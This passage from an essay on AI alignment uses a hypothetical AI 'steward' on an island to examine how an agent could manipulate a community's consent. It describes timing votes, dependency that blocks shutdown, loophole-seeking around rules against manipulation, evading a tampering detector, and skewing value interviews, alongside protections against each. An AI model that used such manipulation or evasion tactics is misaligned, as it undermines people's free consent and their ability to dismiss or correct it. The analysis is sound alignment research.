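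The ban on using results is hard to reconcile with consent, which is supposed to be ongoing and to include reviews of how things have gone. The hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the rewritten loan applications on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made. The islanders can still review the steward's results each year and decide whether to keep it, but the designer should not train the steward on their verdict.

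### Who informs, who counts and who decides

Other protections change how the islanders reach their decision and leave the steward's reward unchanged. Most correspond to conditions in the UN Expert Mechanism's account of free, prior and informed consent.

| Protection | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information from a source the steward does not control | Selective reports | Flattery, and the steward's summaries of that source |
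| A separate body to run the vote | Choosing the roll, the date and the wording | Persuasion before the vote |
| The community's own decision rules | Choosing whom to ask | Pressure on the few who decide |
| Time to deliberate | Haste and short-lived enthusiasm | Persuasion repeated during the wait |
| A usable right to withdraw | A yes won once by surprise | Dependency, and a lasting reason to seek popularity |
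| A working alternative to the steward | Dependency | Running the alternative down |

An independent source would give the islanders information that an indifferent steward has no reason to offer, including a correction when they are about to refuse by mistake. It needs access to the steward's records, or it will only repeat the steward's figures, and it should not be another copy of the same model. The likely weakness is that the steward will be easier to consult. If the island's teachers send round a 40-page report on the archive, many people will ask the steward to summarize it.

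Having a separate body run the vote prevents the easiest tactics, such as holding it while nine opponents are at sea. If someone else sets the date, the voter roll and the wording, the steward has to change people's minds. That takes more effort, but it is still quite possible for an agent that talks to them every day.

The island's own rules keep the steward from taking the question to whichever group will agree, but they may also concentrate the pressure on a small council. To limit that pressure, the council could forbid private conversations with the steward about the decision. Outsiders should be slow to replace the rules with a general vote, because choosing the procedure is part of self-determination.

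Waiting before a vote reduces the steward's influence only if the steward stays quiet about the archive. The effect of a single conversation fades, but a steward that keeps discussing the archive can renew it every day, so a longer wait gives it more opportunities. The island would probably have to switch the steward off, or limit it to language drills, for some weeks before a vote.

### A right to leave and somewhere to go

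The right to withdraw works against the other protections by giving the steward a continuing reason to influence the islanders. If it earns 10 only while consent lasts, it has to keep them on its side every year. Crediting it with the same amount after a withdrawal would remove that reason to influence them, and is perhaps the best use of indifference on the island.

Even a steward that always obeys can make withdrawal too painful to choose. Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot that earns reward for keeping people talking. They define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

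- The agent shuts down whenever people ask it to.
- It makes sure that people are vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off without it.
- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not, on average, leave people below a neutral level.

They prove that an agent with all three properties leaves people at or above the neutral level on average. Without the third property, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

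We can set the island's neutral level at 40, the value the islanders put on a year before the steward arrived. After five years of dependency, a year with the archive is worth 35 to them and a year without the steward is worth 15. Well-informed islanders would therefore keep the steward, even though it would leave if told to and they are worse off than before it came. If the elders' classes had kept running, a year without the steward would still be worth 40, and the islanders would dismiss it.

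An alternative to the steward has to stay in use to remain a real choice, because teachers get out of practice and lesson plans go out of date. The island might keep a third of its children in classes that do not use the steward. This would take money and elders' time, both of which are scarce, and the steward could still weaken the classes by attracting their best pupils or mentioning that the classes are old-fashioned.

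Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, as long as the person was better off overall. A steward could similarly teach well enough that nobody would want to dismiss it, then use its position to influence decisions unrelated to its own future.

### Permission for influence, given in advance

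The islanders will be influenced in any case, so the designer could ask them which kinds of influence they accept. Before the steward arrives, they might agree to let it argue about teaching methods at public meetings and pester adult learners who ask it to, but forbid it to discuss a coming vote during private lessons. With such a list, no one has to estimate what the islanders would have wanted if they had not been influenced, and an inspector can compare the list with records of what the steward said.

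But written rules have gaps. Soares and colleagues warn that penalising deception and manipulation does not remove an agent's reason to influence people, so a capable agent will search for methods the definition doesn't cover. The agent that got past the tampering detector by moving its blocks a little at a time did something similar. Rules about influence would therefore work better for a steward that gains little from breaking them, which is another reason to give the steward the same reward whether the community consents or refuses.

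The steward could also manipulate islanders into relaxing their rules. If it may ask them to do so, it has a reason to make the rules seem tiresome, perhaps by repeatedly apologising that it is not allowed to help. The people most likely to give in may be those who most need protection, such as the 2% of simulated users whom a chatbot learned to exploit. One safeguard would be to let islanders tighten their rules at any time, but loosen them only after a wait and in a conversation with someone other than the steward.

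Early permissions are a problem because people who have never lived with a steward can't foresee everything it might do, and holding them to their first answers would be a form of lock-in. One person's permission also affects others. If 70 islanders let the steward argue for the archive and 30 do not, the 30 will hear its arguments from their relatives anyway. The island would need to agree collectively on some rules that apply to everyone.

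### Recording why people value something

A rating of 90 for the archive doesn't show whether people love it, depend on it or have given up on the classes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with addictions, social pressure and passing fashions, and contain no record of the reasons behind them. It proposes "thick models of value", structured records of what people care about and how those values relate.

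Their main example is a method called moral graph elicitation. In an interview with a language model, participants describe what they would pay attention to in making a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who began with a Biblical prohibition might, on reflection, pay attention to whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgements form a graph, which the researchers can use to identify the values that the group considers wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

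On the island, an interviewer might learn that parents care about whether children hear the language from someone who loves them. This would be more useful than a score of 60 for the classes. If the archive later scored 90 while children heard the language only from recordings, the interview record would give the council a specific reason to question the rating. It might also help the steward suggest something better than either programme, such as paying grandparents to look after children.

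A steward could also manipulate these records. If it conducted the interviews, it could suggest wordings until people agreed with one, then treat their agreement as evidence of what they value. Edelman and colleagues make this criticism of systems that record values as plain text, and it seems to apply to interviews led by a language model too. The steward might also classify "our language must not die" as a slogan and filter it out. Judgements about wisdom would be even easier to manipulate, because islanders whom the steward had converted would sincerely say that they became wiser when they stopped insisting on classes.

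The designer could ask trusted islanders to conduct the interviews before the steward arrives, but the record would become outdated, like any early survey. Reasons might make the record easier to update, because an islander who changes her mind can say what her earlier view overlooked, and her neighbours can consider whether she is right. But a persuasive steward would be good at supplying such reasons. Edelman and colleagues call their approach "still mostly theoretical", and they list as an open question how to tell whether an AI is giving someone real moral help or subtly manipulating them.
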